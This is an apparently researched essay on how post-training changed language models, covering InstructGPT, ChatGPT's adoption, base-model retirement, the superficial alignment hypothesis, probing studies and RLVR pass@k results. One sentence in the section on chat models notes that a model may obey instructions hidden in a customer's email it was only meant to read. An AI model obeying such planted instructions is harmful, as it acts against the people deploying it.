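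Lee and colleagues proved these results only for linear attention on this kind of problem, whereas real language models have many layers and non-linear attention. Their post-training also covers many kinds of requests, some of which include examples, such as the few-shot prompts that OpenAI's contractors wrote for InstructGPT. To check a real model, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on humanities questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy when the prompt had no examples and lowered it when the prompt had seven. Changing only the value matrices gave a similar gain without examples and preserved accuracy with them. Because this model was already an assistant, the experiment tested the effect of narrow extra training and doesn't show that ordinary post-training does the same damage.

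OpenAI's early assistants suggest that training a model to follow instructions need not stop it from learning from examples. Text-davinci-002 could still learn reversed labels from its prompt after supervised fine-tuning. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* reports that text-davinci-003, which had also been through RLHF, did better with three examples than with none on seven of eight tests. Its score on SQuAD 1.1 rose from 78.2 to 89.8, while its score on the film-review test fell from 92.5 to 88.7.

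## How the use of language models changed

In the summer of 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 in a private beta through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send the model text and receive text back (OpenAI, 2020). The API returned a continuation meant to match the input's pattern, and customers could "program" it by showing it a few examples. Over the next six years, OpenAI moved its customers to instructions, conversations and agents, and it scheduled its last models that only continued text for shutdown in September 2026.

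### Sorting emails, from 2020 to 2026

Suppose a shop wants to sort its customers' emails into billing, delivery, returns and other. In 2020, its developer might have written this:

```
The following is a list of customer emails and the kind of problem in each.

Email: I was charged twice for my March order.
Kind: billing

Email: The tracking page hasn't changed for nine days.
Kind: delivery

Email: These boots are too small. Can I swap them?
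Kind: returns

Email: My parcel arrived but the box was empty.
Kind:
```

The layout resembles that of the prompts Ouyang and colleagues made up to illustrate what GPT-3's customers sent, such as a list of products with the type of each. The developer also had to cut the output off at the line break, because the model would probably go on to invent another email. The developer then had to test the prompt, since a different choice or order of examples could change the answers.

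OpenAI offered a first InstructGPT model, trained only on demonstrations, as a beta in January 2021. A year later it made updated InstructGPT models the default in its API. The shop could now send this:

```
Sort this email into one of four categories: billing, delivery, returns, other.
Reply with the category only.

My parcel arrived but the box was empty.
```

Anyone in the shop could write or change that instruction. If empty boxes should count as returns, they could add a sentence saying so, whereas an example would only imply the rule. The instruction would also save the shop money, because it makes the prompt shorter and API customers pay by the token. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, gives a 2023 price of $20 per million tokens for both davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model, and text-davinci-003. If each email has 150 tokens, the prompt would have about 650 tokens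 with three examples and about 200 with the instruction. Sorting 10,000 emails would then cost around $130 with examples and $40 without.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022, let people hold a conversation with the model instead of making a single request. An employee could paste in an email, ask for its category, object to the answer and then ask for a draft reply. In March 2023, OpenAI gave developers an API that worked the same way. Their software sends the model a list of messages, each marked as coming from the developer, the user or the model. Developers put standing instructions in a system prompt, which the software places before every conversation and users normally don't see. The shop's four categories would go there, and each email would arrive as a user's message.

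Users of GPT-3 had already improvised something like a system prompt. One of the sample prompts from Ouyang and colleagues introduces a conversation with an AI assistant that is "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly". For a base model, this description only made friendly lines a more likely continuation of the script. Post-training teaches a chat model to treat the system prompt as instructions. It also creates a new weakness, because the model may obey instructions in a customer's email that it was only meant to read.

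An agent is a model that a program runs repeatedly, with tools such as access to a mailbox, until it has finished a task. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI released an API for building agents in September 2026 and added scheduled tasks in October. The shop could now tell an agent to go through the new emails every morning, answer questions about delivery from the tracking data, and leave refunds for a person to approve. An agent's error may reach the customer, whereas an error in 2020 put an email in the wrong folder. As a further check, the developer can have a second model approve or refuse some of the agent's requests to use its tools.

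The shop does not need an agent for sorting alone. In October 2026, OpenAI also released the Decisions API, which returns only answers of a fixed type and accepts up to 400 questions in one request. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's developer conference, describes it as a small model that chooses among preset options in a fraction of a second. As in 2020, the shop's software receives only a label, but the developer can now specify the labels in words.

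### What people ask for

The prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data give an early picture of demand. Contractors sorted them into ten kinds:

| Kind of request | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Generation (writing a new text) | 45.6 |
| Open questions | 12.4 |
| Brainstorming | 11.2 |
| Chat | 8.4 |
| Rewriting | 6.6 |
| Summarising | 4.2 |
| Classification | 3.5 |
| Other | 3.5 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 2.6 |
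| Extracting information | 1.9 |

Sorting emails would count as classification, which is near the bottom of the table. But the table covers only prompts that people typed into the web page where OpenAI's customers tried out its models. OpenAI left out traffic from finished products, so a program that sorted thousands of emails a day would not have been counted.

The best-known later source is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by researchers at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises the results. By mid-2025, more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week and sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 25 a week per user. Over 70% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. About a tenth involved tutoring. Among work messages, 56% asked the model to perform a task rather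 than, for example, answer a question. The study's categories don't match those of the InstructGPT data, so comparing the two can't show whether any one kind of request became more common. In 2021, the users were customers of a developer service, most of them from a waiting list, but by 2025 they included about a tenth of the world's adults.

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to a speech by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recorded in Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). CTV News puts the number at 900 million in late February 2026 and says OpenAI reached a billion active users later than it first expected, amid stronger competition. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), gave this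 as ChatGPT's total, but OpenAI's wording, "our collective 1.2B weekly users", may include users of its other products.

Use of language models by software has grown faster than the number of users. Altman said in his speech that the API handled 200 million tokens a minute in 2023 and 6 billion in October 2025, and OpenAI reported more than 15 billion in 2026. Traffic grew 75-fold while ChatGPT's weekly users grew about ninefold. Some of the increase must come from longer documents and from models that write out their reasoning, so it does not mean 75 times as many tasks. Agents still have a small share of users. IT之家 reports that Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's main agent products, have 35 million weekly users, about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion.

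### Did RLHF cause the growth?

Many accounts of ChatGPT credit its success to RLHF. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. GPT-3 already had most of the abilities that people wanted.
2. Few people used them because it took skill to write a prompt that worked.
3. Post-training made that skill unnecessary, and did so cheaply.
4. RLHF, as the main part of post-training, therefore brought language models into general use.

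When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it wrote that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. It reasoned that the training had little capacity to teach new abilities because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. This is indirect evidence, since a small amount of training could still teach something important. But the examples in GPT-3's prompts also seemed mostly to direct the model to tasks it could already do.

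The claim about cost is the strongest of the four. Post-training the largest InstructGPT took only 1.8% as much compute as pre-training GPT-3. That figure excludes experimental runs and the contractors' pay, but Ouyang and colleagues write that the total cost including those was still a fraction of GPT-3's. They also note that the training helped customers more than a hundredfold increase in model size, since labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. If supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the model's improvement at following instructions, most of that improvement took only about 0.13% of the compute used for pre-training. That would strengthen the case for post-training but weaken the case for RLHF.

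It is harder to show that difficulty with prompting kept people from using language models. GPT-3 was hard to prompt, but most people never tried it because they were not developers, had not heard of the API or were still on the waiting list. We can learn little from low use before 2022 about which of these barriers mattered most.

The timing also suggests that following instructions well was not enough to attract a mass audience. InstructGPT had been in beta for more than a year when it became the default in January 2022, and ChatGPT came ten months after that. During those months, a customer could type a plain request into a web page and usually get a sensible reply. *An AI to follow instructions* (Axios, 2022) covered the change at the time, but nothing like the later rush of users followed. Jan Leike of OpenAI said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*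 (Heaven, 2023) that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year and that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable.

This test is weaker evidence about RLHF in the strict sense, because OpenAI's main instruction-following models for most of 2022 had only supervised fine-tuning. Text-davinci-003, which added reinforcement learning, came out in the same week as ChatGPT, so we can't use the dates to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of ChatGPT's launch. Reinforcement learning may have made the replies just pleasant enough for the public to like them.

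ChatGPT differed from the earlier service in several other ways, most obviously in its chat window. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the team that built ChatGPT, told Heaven that users "can get to what they want by going back and forth". A person who doesn't know how to phrase a request can correct the result afterwards, which makes prompting skill matter even less. A chat window was not sufficient either. Liam Fedus, who also worked on ChatGPT, recalled that success had seemed unlikely because so many others had already tried to build a general chatbot. He added that training on conversations had a big positive effect, so the effects of the interface and the training can't be neatly separated.

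The effect of free access is harder to assess. ChatGPT was free, required no programming and was the first model OpenAI pitched to the public. These changes arrived on the same day as the chat window, so their effects are hard to separate. The trial before the launch provides a little evidence. In an interview at the University of California, Berkeley, Schulman told Manke that 30 or 40 friends and family members had tested the chat model and "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it", even though they had a trained model, a chat window and presumably free access. Schulman attributes ChatGPT's later popularity partly to people showing each other how to use it, which a few dozen private testers could hardly do on the same scale.

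A stronger base model may have been necessary, but it probably does not explain the sudden rise. Schulman told Heaven that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and the models OpenAI already offered. That comparison leaves out the improvement from the original GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, the family from which OpenAI made ChatGPT. A free chatbot built on the original GPT-3, from 2020, might have made too many mistakes to keep its users. Schulman suggested to Manke that ChatGPT had just passed a threshold in how rarely it made things up. Better models and added functions such as web search are a much more plausible cause of the growth since 2023. We can't learn much about that later growth from the launch of one chatbot in 2022.

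These recollections deserve some caution because they come from people who built ChatGPT, speaking after it had succeeded, and Leike admitted to Heaven that the team did not know what had made it spread. The staff's expectations before the launch are better evidence. Willison (2023) quotes an account of a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. A million people signed up within five days. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled that "none of us were that enamored by it" (Forbes, quoted in Willison, 2025). The company had shelved the chatbot that autumn in favour of more specialised products, before changing its mind in November.

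OpenAI's staff were indifferent to ChatGPT partly because the company had already trained GPT-4, and ChatGPT looked weak to people who had seen both. Their indifference also fits the claim that ChatGPT reduced the skill needed to use a language model. The staff already knew how to get good results from one, so they gained little from a model that was easier to use and could easily underestimate how much it would help other people.

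Post-training was probably necessary for general use, because a free chat window connected to the original GPT-3 would often have answered a question with more questions. But when general use began depended more on OpenAI's decision to offer the public such a model as a free chat service than on post-training itself. How much reinforcement learning contributed beyond supervised fine-tuning is unknown. Finding out would have required offering the public both kinds of model through the same free website.

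### Who can still use a base model

As chat grew, OpenAI phased out text completion, the older way of using its models. In July 2023, it labelled its completion interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models for it. On 4 January 2024, it shut down the original GPT-3 base models and the first InstructGPT models.

Two replacement base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, stayed available. On its page for davinci-002, the larger of the two, OpenAI rated the model's intelligence as low and advised most customers to use a chat model. Its training data ended in September 2021, so customers who wanted an OpenAI base model had one that was years behind the company's assistants. From October 2024 they could no longer start new fine-tuning runs on either model, which removed one of the main reasons to use them. OpenAI scheduled both for shutdown on 28 September 2026 and recommended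 small chat models as replacements. The two base models no longer appear in OpenAI's newer list of upcoming shutdowns, which begins in December, so they have presumably been shut down.

Some developers still publish base models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download. The Allen Institute publishes the base models for Olmo 3, and researchers have recently tested base versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-14B. Developers release some models only as assistants, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3 32B. There are few figures on who uses base models. The clearest users are researchers who study what post-training changes, and companies or laboratories that want to do their own post-training. Some researchers also use base models to simulate how people answer questions.

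Some of the controls that people used with base models are also disappearing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its most capable model, but developers cannot set its temperature or see its token probabilities, according to the Changelog. The correction for biased prompts that Zhao and colleagues devised in 2021 requires those probabilities, so developers could not use it if they suspected a similar bias in GPT-6 Astra.

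## Whether the training adds ability or brings it out

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it described the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. Whether that is right depends on what counts as having an ability. Suppose a base model solves a mathematics problem once in 100 tries, and 60 times in 100 after post-training. A user who asks once is now far more likely to get a correct solution. But the base model could already write one, so the training may only have made it do so more often.

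A model has an ability if it can produce a correct result within a stated number of tries. Its reliability is the share of tries that succeed. Elicitation is getting a model to show an ability it already has, through a better prompt, more tries or further training. In the example, reliability rose from 1% to 60%. The base model had a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries, so under that limit it already had the ability. The ability looks new if the limit is eight tries, because the base model's chance was then only 8%.

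The number of tries must be limited, because with unlimited tries a language model would eventually write almost any proof, and so would a program that picks letters at random. Luck also matters when answers are short, since a model that guesses small whole numbers will sometimes be right about problems it cannot solve.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA*, a 2023 paper by Chunting Zhou and colleagues, makes the best-known claim that post-training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pre-training, and that post-training teaches it which format to use with users. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence for the hypothesis into three kinds.

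One kind of evidence comes from the amount of fine-tuning data. LIMA fine-tuned a pre-trained model on 1,000 examples and got a model that followed instructions well. By comparison, InstructGPT's supervised stage used about 12,700 prompts, and Olmo 3 Think's used 2.3 million examples. A thousand examples can cover only a small fraction of what users ask about, so most of the knowledge in the LIMA model's answers must have come from pre-training.

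Another kind of evidence is the number of parameters that fine-tuning needs to train. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original model and trains a small addition to it. For a layer that multiplies its input by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might add the product of a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix. These two have about 65,500 numbers in total, 0.4% as many as the original. Fine-tuning this way often works well when the trained parameters number less than 1% of the model's.

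The last kind of evidence involves no training. URIAL, a method that Lin and colleagues published in 2024, gets a base model to follow instructions by putting an explanation of the task and a few solved examples before the user's request. Lake and colleagues (2025) also used results from well-designed prompts to argue for the hypothesis. Since prompting doesn't change the weights, the model could already do whatever it does under such a prompt, except for using information in the prompt itself.

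These findings show that a small change can have a large effect, but they do not rule out that it also adds something, since one sentence can give a model a fact it had no way of knowing. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Nathan Lambert (2025) raised a different objection. They reasoned that if the ability were already there, a few examples should bring out nearly all of it and performance should then level off. On many tasks, performance keeps rising with more fine-tuning or post-training, so they concluded that the hypothesis is incomplete.

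That objection is weaker if the scores come from one try per problem. A model whose success rate climbs from 1% to 60% over a long training run will show a steadily rising score, even though it could occasionally solve the problem at the start. But the objection does show that the hypothesis is incomplete, because it is unclear how much performance a small amount of training has to recover for the hypothesis to hold.

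### How long a program the task needs

Vergara-Browne and colleagues fill this gap by measuring the length of a computer program. Take a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$. The complexity of the task, given the model, is

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\,\text{length}(P):\ \text{score}(P,\theta)\ge\delta\,\}$$

where $P$ is any program that may run the model. This is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score with the model's help. Without a model, a program that solves school mathematics problems in plain English would presumably have to be very long. On this reading, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that there are many such tasks for which a short program is enough once it can use a pre-trained model.

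Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers looked for short programs and recorded the shortest they found. Each program consists of a Python script and the data it uses, which may be a prompt, some training examples or the weights of a small addition like LoRA's. The model and standard software libraries don't count toward the program's length. The script stores text in compressed form using the model's own predictions, so predictable text adds little to the length. A token with a predicted probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, and a token with a probability of 0.01 takes 6.6.

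The experiments tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. Most used models from before mid-training, the stage in which Olmo 3 sees many instructions with replies. With no adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A 545-byte program raised the larger Olmo 3 to 72.2%. On English-to-French translation, a 499-byte program raised the smaller Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU.

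The shortest successful programs were mostly prompts. Somewhat longer ones trained the model on a few examples, and the longest included added weights. In one comparison, the larger Olmo 3 reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph in the ImageNet dataset.

The 545-byte result is the better evidence for elicitation. At roughly one bit per character, 545 bytes can hold several hundred words, which is enough to show a model how to lay out a solution but hardly enough to teach it arithmetic. By the same estimate, 151 kilobytes can hold some 200,000 words, as much as two long books. That is tiny next to the terabytes of pre-training text but enough to teach something new, yet the extra capacity raised the score by only six points.

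A similar calculation shows a limit on how much information any fine-tuning can add. Earlier researchers had compressed the difference between a pre-trained and a fine-tuned model to about one bit per parameter, and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. For SmolLM3, one bit per parameter would still be 3 billion bits. The largest dataset in these experiments takes up only 30 million bits. A program that contains the dataset can repeat the training, so the fine-tuned model cannot contain more than 30 million bits of new information.

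Another test of the hypothesis, *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), counted as superficial only what a model can do when training changes its output layer alone. Mathematics required changes beyond that layer, and the paper concluded that learning to reason is not superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training the output layer produces programs that are neither short nor accurate. A model can already have knowledge that a simple change to its output layer does not bring out.

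The researchers answer Raghavendra and colleagues by including the target score in the definition. A task can need only a short program to reach 72% but a very long one to reach 95%. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 hardly improved on 78.4% even with the largest programs tried, so the remaining problems may need far more information. This answer accommodates the objection more than it refutes it. The researchers set no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score, and say that no principled one seems available, so the hypothesis is a matter of degree and no single experiment could prove it false.

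A short program may also be hard to find. The measure includes only the length of the finished program, so a small set of added weights counts as a short program even if producing it took a large dataset and many trial runs.

### What post-training does to the program

Two of the models were also tested at different stages of training. No program got a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with random weights past 1.1% on GSM8K. After pre-training, its best score was 67.6%, but reaching it took a program of about 625 kilobytes. SmolLM3 needed a 6.2-gigabyte program to reach its best score after pre-training. That is roughly the size of the model, so the program was in effect replacing it. After post-training, both models came close to their best scores with programs of little more than a kilobyte, about 500 times smaller for Olmo 3 and 5 million times smaller for SmolLM3.

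Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training bringing pre-trained knowledge to the surface, but it is weak evidence for that. Any successful training leaves less for a program to supply, whether it taught the model something new or only made existing knowledge easier to reach. Both models' post-training had also included the training data for GSM8K and the instruction-following test, as the researchers point out.

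SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K also rose with post-training, from 58.4% to 82.8%. If post-training only made existing abilities easier to reach, a long enough program should have got that score out of the pre-trained model, but the search found none that did. It may have missed one, but post-training appears to have added some ability.

Further training of finished assistants provides more evidence. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuned four assistants on new documents, such as invented news reports. One Qwen model lost nearly 15 points on following instructions and more than 25 on mathematics. Its scores barely changed on tests that post-training had hardly improved, including tests of academic knowledge. Tasks that had gained more from post-training tended to lose more, with a correlation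 of about 0.9. The model seemed to move back towards its pre-trained state. This fits the picture of post-training as a thin layer over the pre-trained model, although a new ability might be just as easy to lose.

### What a model represents and what its answers use

Researchers can also look inside a model for information that its answers don't reflect. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its internal state. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from those numbers. If the probe is right where the model's answer is wrong, the information was present but the model didn't use it in its answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with model answers for six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions.

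In one task the models had to judge whether a German text was written by a person or by an AI. Larger models find this hard too: in a pilot test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 recognised at most 7% and 14% of the chat messages they had written themselves. The main experiment used chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries. Laubrock took the difference between the model's log probabilities for answering "AI" and "human" as its score for a text. Accuracy is then the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one, so 50% is guessing. (Laubrock reports a related measure, $d'$, where accuracy is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.)

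Probes typically reached 83% on the chat messages, 97% on the newspaper passages and over 99% on the textbook summaries. The models' answers were mostly close to guessing, and post-training made them worse in 14 of 18 comparisons, with an average drop of 10 percentage points. Google's Gemma 3 12B had one of the larger drops, from 88% to 68% on the textbook summaries. Qwen3 8B fell from 40% to 24% on the newspaper passages, so after post-training it rated human writing as more AI-like than AI writing. The size of the drop varied a good deal with the wording of the question.

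A second task gave the opposite result. The models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true, since Bokaro is in India. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100 | 71 | 99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 100 | 27 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100 | 52 | 99 |
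| Gemma 3 12B | 100 | 92 | 100 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A probe could read the truth of these statements from every base model, but four of the six did not use it properly in their answers. A further probe suggests why. When trained on plain statements and applied to negated ones, it got the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models backwards, as if it were picking up whether the city and the country belong together and ignoring the "not". Post-training repaired the answers. (The Gemma base models rarely answered with "True" or "False" at all, so their figures are less certain.)

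Post-training changed little on ordinary statements about a range of facts. OLMo 2's answers were already almost as accurate as the probe, and both fell well short of perfect because the model lacked some of the facts. As the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, post-training therefore helped where the model represented the truth but did not use it in its answers, and hardly at all where the knowledge was missing.

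The probe results on authorship are weaker support, because a probe is itself trained and can find patterns that the model cannot use. A classifier that only counted words did as well as the probes on these texts, so the probes could have succeeded even if the model had no ability to recognise authorship.

Post-training also changed more than the format of the models' answers. Laubrock built hybrid models with lower layers from one version of a model and upper layers from another. When the fine-tuned Apertus got its first 8 of 32 layers from the base model, it judged the textbook summaries as well as the base model did. If post-training changed only how a model words its conclusions, this hybrid should have performed like the fine-tuned model, which supplied its upper layers. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning changed how the model represents a negated statement, and copying only those representations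 into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement.

In OLMo 2 and Apertus, most of both changes came with supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. Their direction may depend on what the fine-tuning data contain. OLMo 2's data included 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true, but a search found none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test this, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled examples of judging whether an AI had written a news article. The labelled examples raised accuracy on the newspaper passages from 48% to 94%, so about 2,000 examples were enough to connect the model's answers to information it already had. But they lowered accuracy on chat messages from 51% to 34%, because the signs of AI authorship in news articles do not carry over to chat.

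### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

There is less direct evidence about RLHF in the strict sense. The formula for the best model under a KL penalty only rescales the probabilities of replies that the reference model could already write, and GPT-4's average score on a set of exams was almost the same before and after RLHF. Most of the recent dispute is about RLVR rather than RLHF. RLVR's reward comes from checking answers instead of from human preferences, so findings about one may not hold for the other.

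The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, its pass@k for that problem is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. In practice, researchers sample $N$ answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate pass@k as $1-\binom{N-c}{k}/\binom{N}{k}$. That is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $N$ include a correct one. Pass@1 measures reliability. Pass@256 is closer to ability, with the limit set at 256 tries.

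The two can move in opposite directions. Here is an invented test with two problems, where the base model solves problem B once in 100 tries:

| | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 50% | 95% |
| Success rate on problem B | 1% | 0.1% |
| Pass@1 | 25.5% | 47.6% |
| Pass@16 | 57.4% | 50.8% |
| Pass@256 | 96.2% | 61.3% |

Training nearly doubled the score on a single try, but the trained model will often fail problem B even with 256 tries.

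Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models in 2025, across several algorithms, model families and subjects. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them when both had many tries. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR does not give a model reasoning ability beyond what its base model has, and mostly makes the model more likely to find solutions it could already write. Researchers often call this effect "sharpening".

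The conclusion is plausible because RLVR can only reward solutions that the model produces, and a group of answers that are all wrong gives no training signal. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that if the model solves a problem once in 100 tries, 92.3% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same parameters and can make the rare solution even rarer.

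Zhou trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model three times on competition problems. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 slipped from 69.1% to 68.3%, about as much as one run differed from another. The losses were concentrated on problems that the base model solved rarely. (How many there were is unclear, since the paper lists an average of 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 in all groups together.)

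### Problems gained and problems lost

A model can learn to solve new problems while its average score stays level or falls, if it loses the ability to solve as many or more others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems to check for this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained 20 times over on a set of about 7,500 mathematics problems. With GRPO, the usual algorithm, pass@1 on a related test, MATH-500, rose from 64.5% to 77.5%, while pass@256 fell from 96.2% to 93.0%.

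They attribute the decline to training that continues after it has stopped being useful. If one of eight sampled answers is correct, the model's success rate on that problem is probably around 1 in 8, so it is practically certain to succeed within 256 tries. More training on the problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256, and it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. On two harder tests, the last 15 passes through the data raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

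On three tests the model had not trained on, the base model solved 711 problems at least once in 256 tries and never solved the other 265. This is how those problems fared by the end of training:

| | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 38 of 265 | 152 of 711 |
| Changes involving at least five correct answers | 3 | 32 |

The second row helps rule out chance. A model whose success rate hasn't changed may get no correct answers in one set of 256 and one in the next. If it gets $c$ correct answers across both sets, the probability that all of them fall in the later set is $\binom{256}{c}/\binom{512}{c}$, which is 50% for one answer but only 3% for five.

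The losses are clearly not due to chance alone, which would produce about as many gains as losses. The gains are less certain. Only three of the 38 gains pass the stricter test, and among hundreds of problems one or two could pass by luck. There were more gains earlier in training (70 after the second pass through the data), but many of these also rested on a single correct answer. Yuan and colleagues are right that a falling average doesn't prove that nothing was gained, but their own counts show that standard training produced few lasting gains.

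They also tried training only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. But the base model can often solve such problems. If it has a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 tries, it will still get all eight answers wrong 87% of the time. The clearest achievement of a refined version of the method was preventing losses in pass@256, which stayed within half a point of the base model's on three of four tests. On the fourth, the 2025 AIME competition, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30 in a single training run.

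### Does a rise in pass@256 show sharpening?

Bangera and Gupta (2026) defend the sharpening view in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*. They tested versions saved during the RLVR training of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They say this proves that the model already had the knowledge.

A rise in pass@256, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 tries, suggests that training added ability rather than only bringing it out. If training only made the model more likely to give answers it could already reach, pass@256 would stay level or fall, as in the results of Yue and colleagues.

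The increase is also too small to support either side. The figures come from 128 problems, so the increase is three problems, from 121 to 124. Even if no problem moved the other way, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four, and all upwards one time in eight.

The high starting figure is better evidence for their view, since it shows that nearly all the problems were within reach early in the run. But the first version they tested had already been through the earlier stages of post-training and 200 steps of RLVR, so the figure shows little about what the base model could do or what those 200 steps added.

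Bangera and Gupta also planted arithmetic errors in the model's solutions and trained probes to detect them from its internal states. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, where guessing would score 0.5. These steady scores suggest that the later part of RLVR did not change how the model represents such errors. The result is narrow, though, because a model could learn new ways of solving problems without getting better at noticing wrong sums.

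### When better steps make a new ability

The strongest argument that RLVR can create abilities is that making a model's existing skills more reliable can let it solve problems it almost always failed before. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that a model must get every step right to solve a problem with several steps. If it gets each step right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it solves a five-step problem with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, without teaching it any new skills, that probability rises to 16.8%.

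To test this, they invented four kinds of symbolic calculation, such as adding up moves along a line written in a cipher. They trained models only on single steps and tested them on problems with two to five. Before training, the models had failed some of these problems in all 128 tries. RLVR made 22.6% of them solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. The models had never practised combining steps during this training. (Most were already assistants, so the experiment isolates what RLVR adds to an earlier model but does not compare a base model with its finished assistant.)

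The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some individual steps they had previously done well, apparently because it rewards average performance, even if particular skills decline. The Qwen models declined much less.

Whether the newly solvable problems count as new abilities depends on the success rate required. Wang and colleagues treat a rate below about 2.3% as inability, so by their definition a model that solves a problem once in 100 tries cannot solve it. Under pass@256, which counts a problem as solved if any of 256 tries succeeds, it very probably can. Even the five-step problem, with a success rate of 0.24%, would be solved at least once in 256 tries nearly half the time. Much of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Yue and colleagues comes from this difference in standards.

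For long tasks, the stricter limit on the number of attempts seems more sensible. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 50 steps without an error in about 0.5% of attempts, compared with about 60% for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time. Someone using an agent for such a task cannot run it hundreds of times and pick out the one good result, particularly if nothing can check the result automatically. Sharpening can therefore turn a model that is useless for the task into one that can do it.

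A model can also gain abilities from solutions it would not have found itself. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared two training methods on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. In the other method, a stronger model wrote solutions to about 20 problems that the student model rarely or never solved, and the student trained on these solutions before continuing with RLVR. After three such rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above that of the starting models.

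The gain cannot be credited to RLVR alone, because the student was first trained to imitate correct solutions from another source. But combining imitation with RLVR is common. Olmo 3 Think, for example, learned from millions of solutions by stronger models before its reinforcement learning began. An assistant trained that way may well solve problems that its base model could not, even if RLVR by itself only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

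## Truthfulness, toxicity, refusals and flattery

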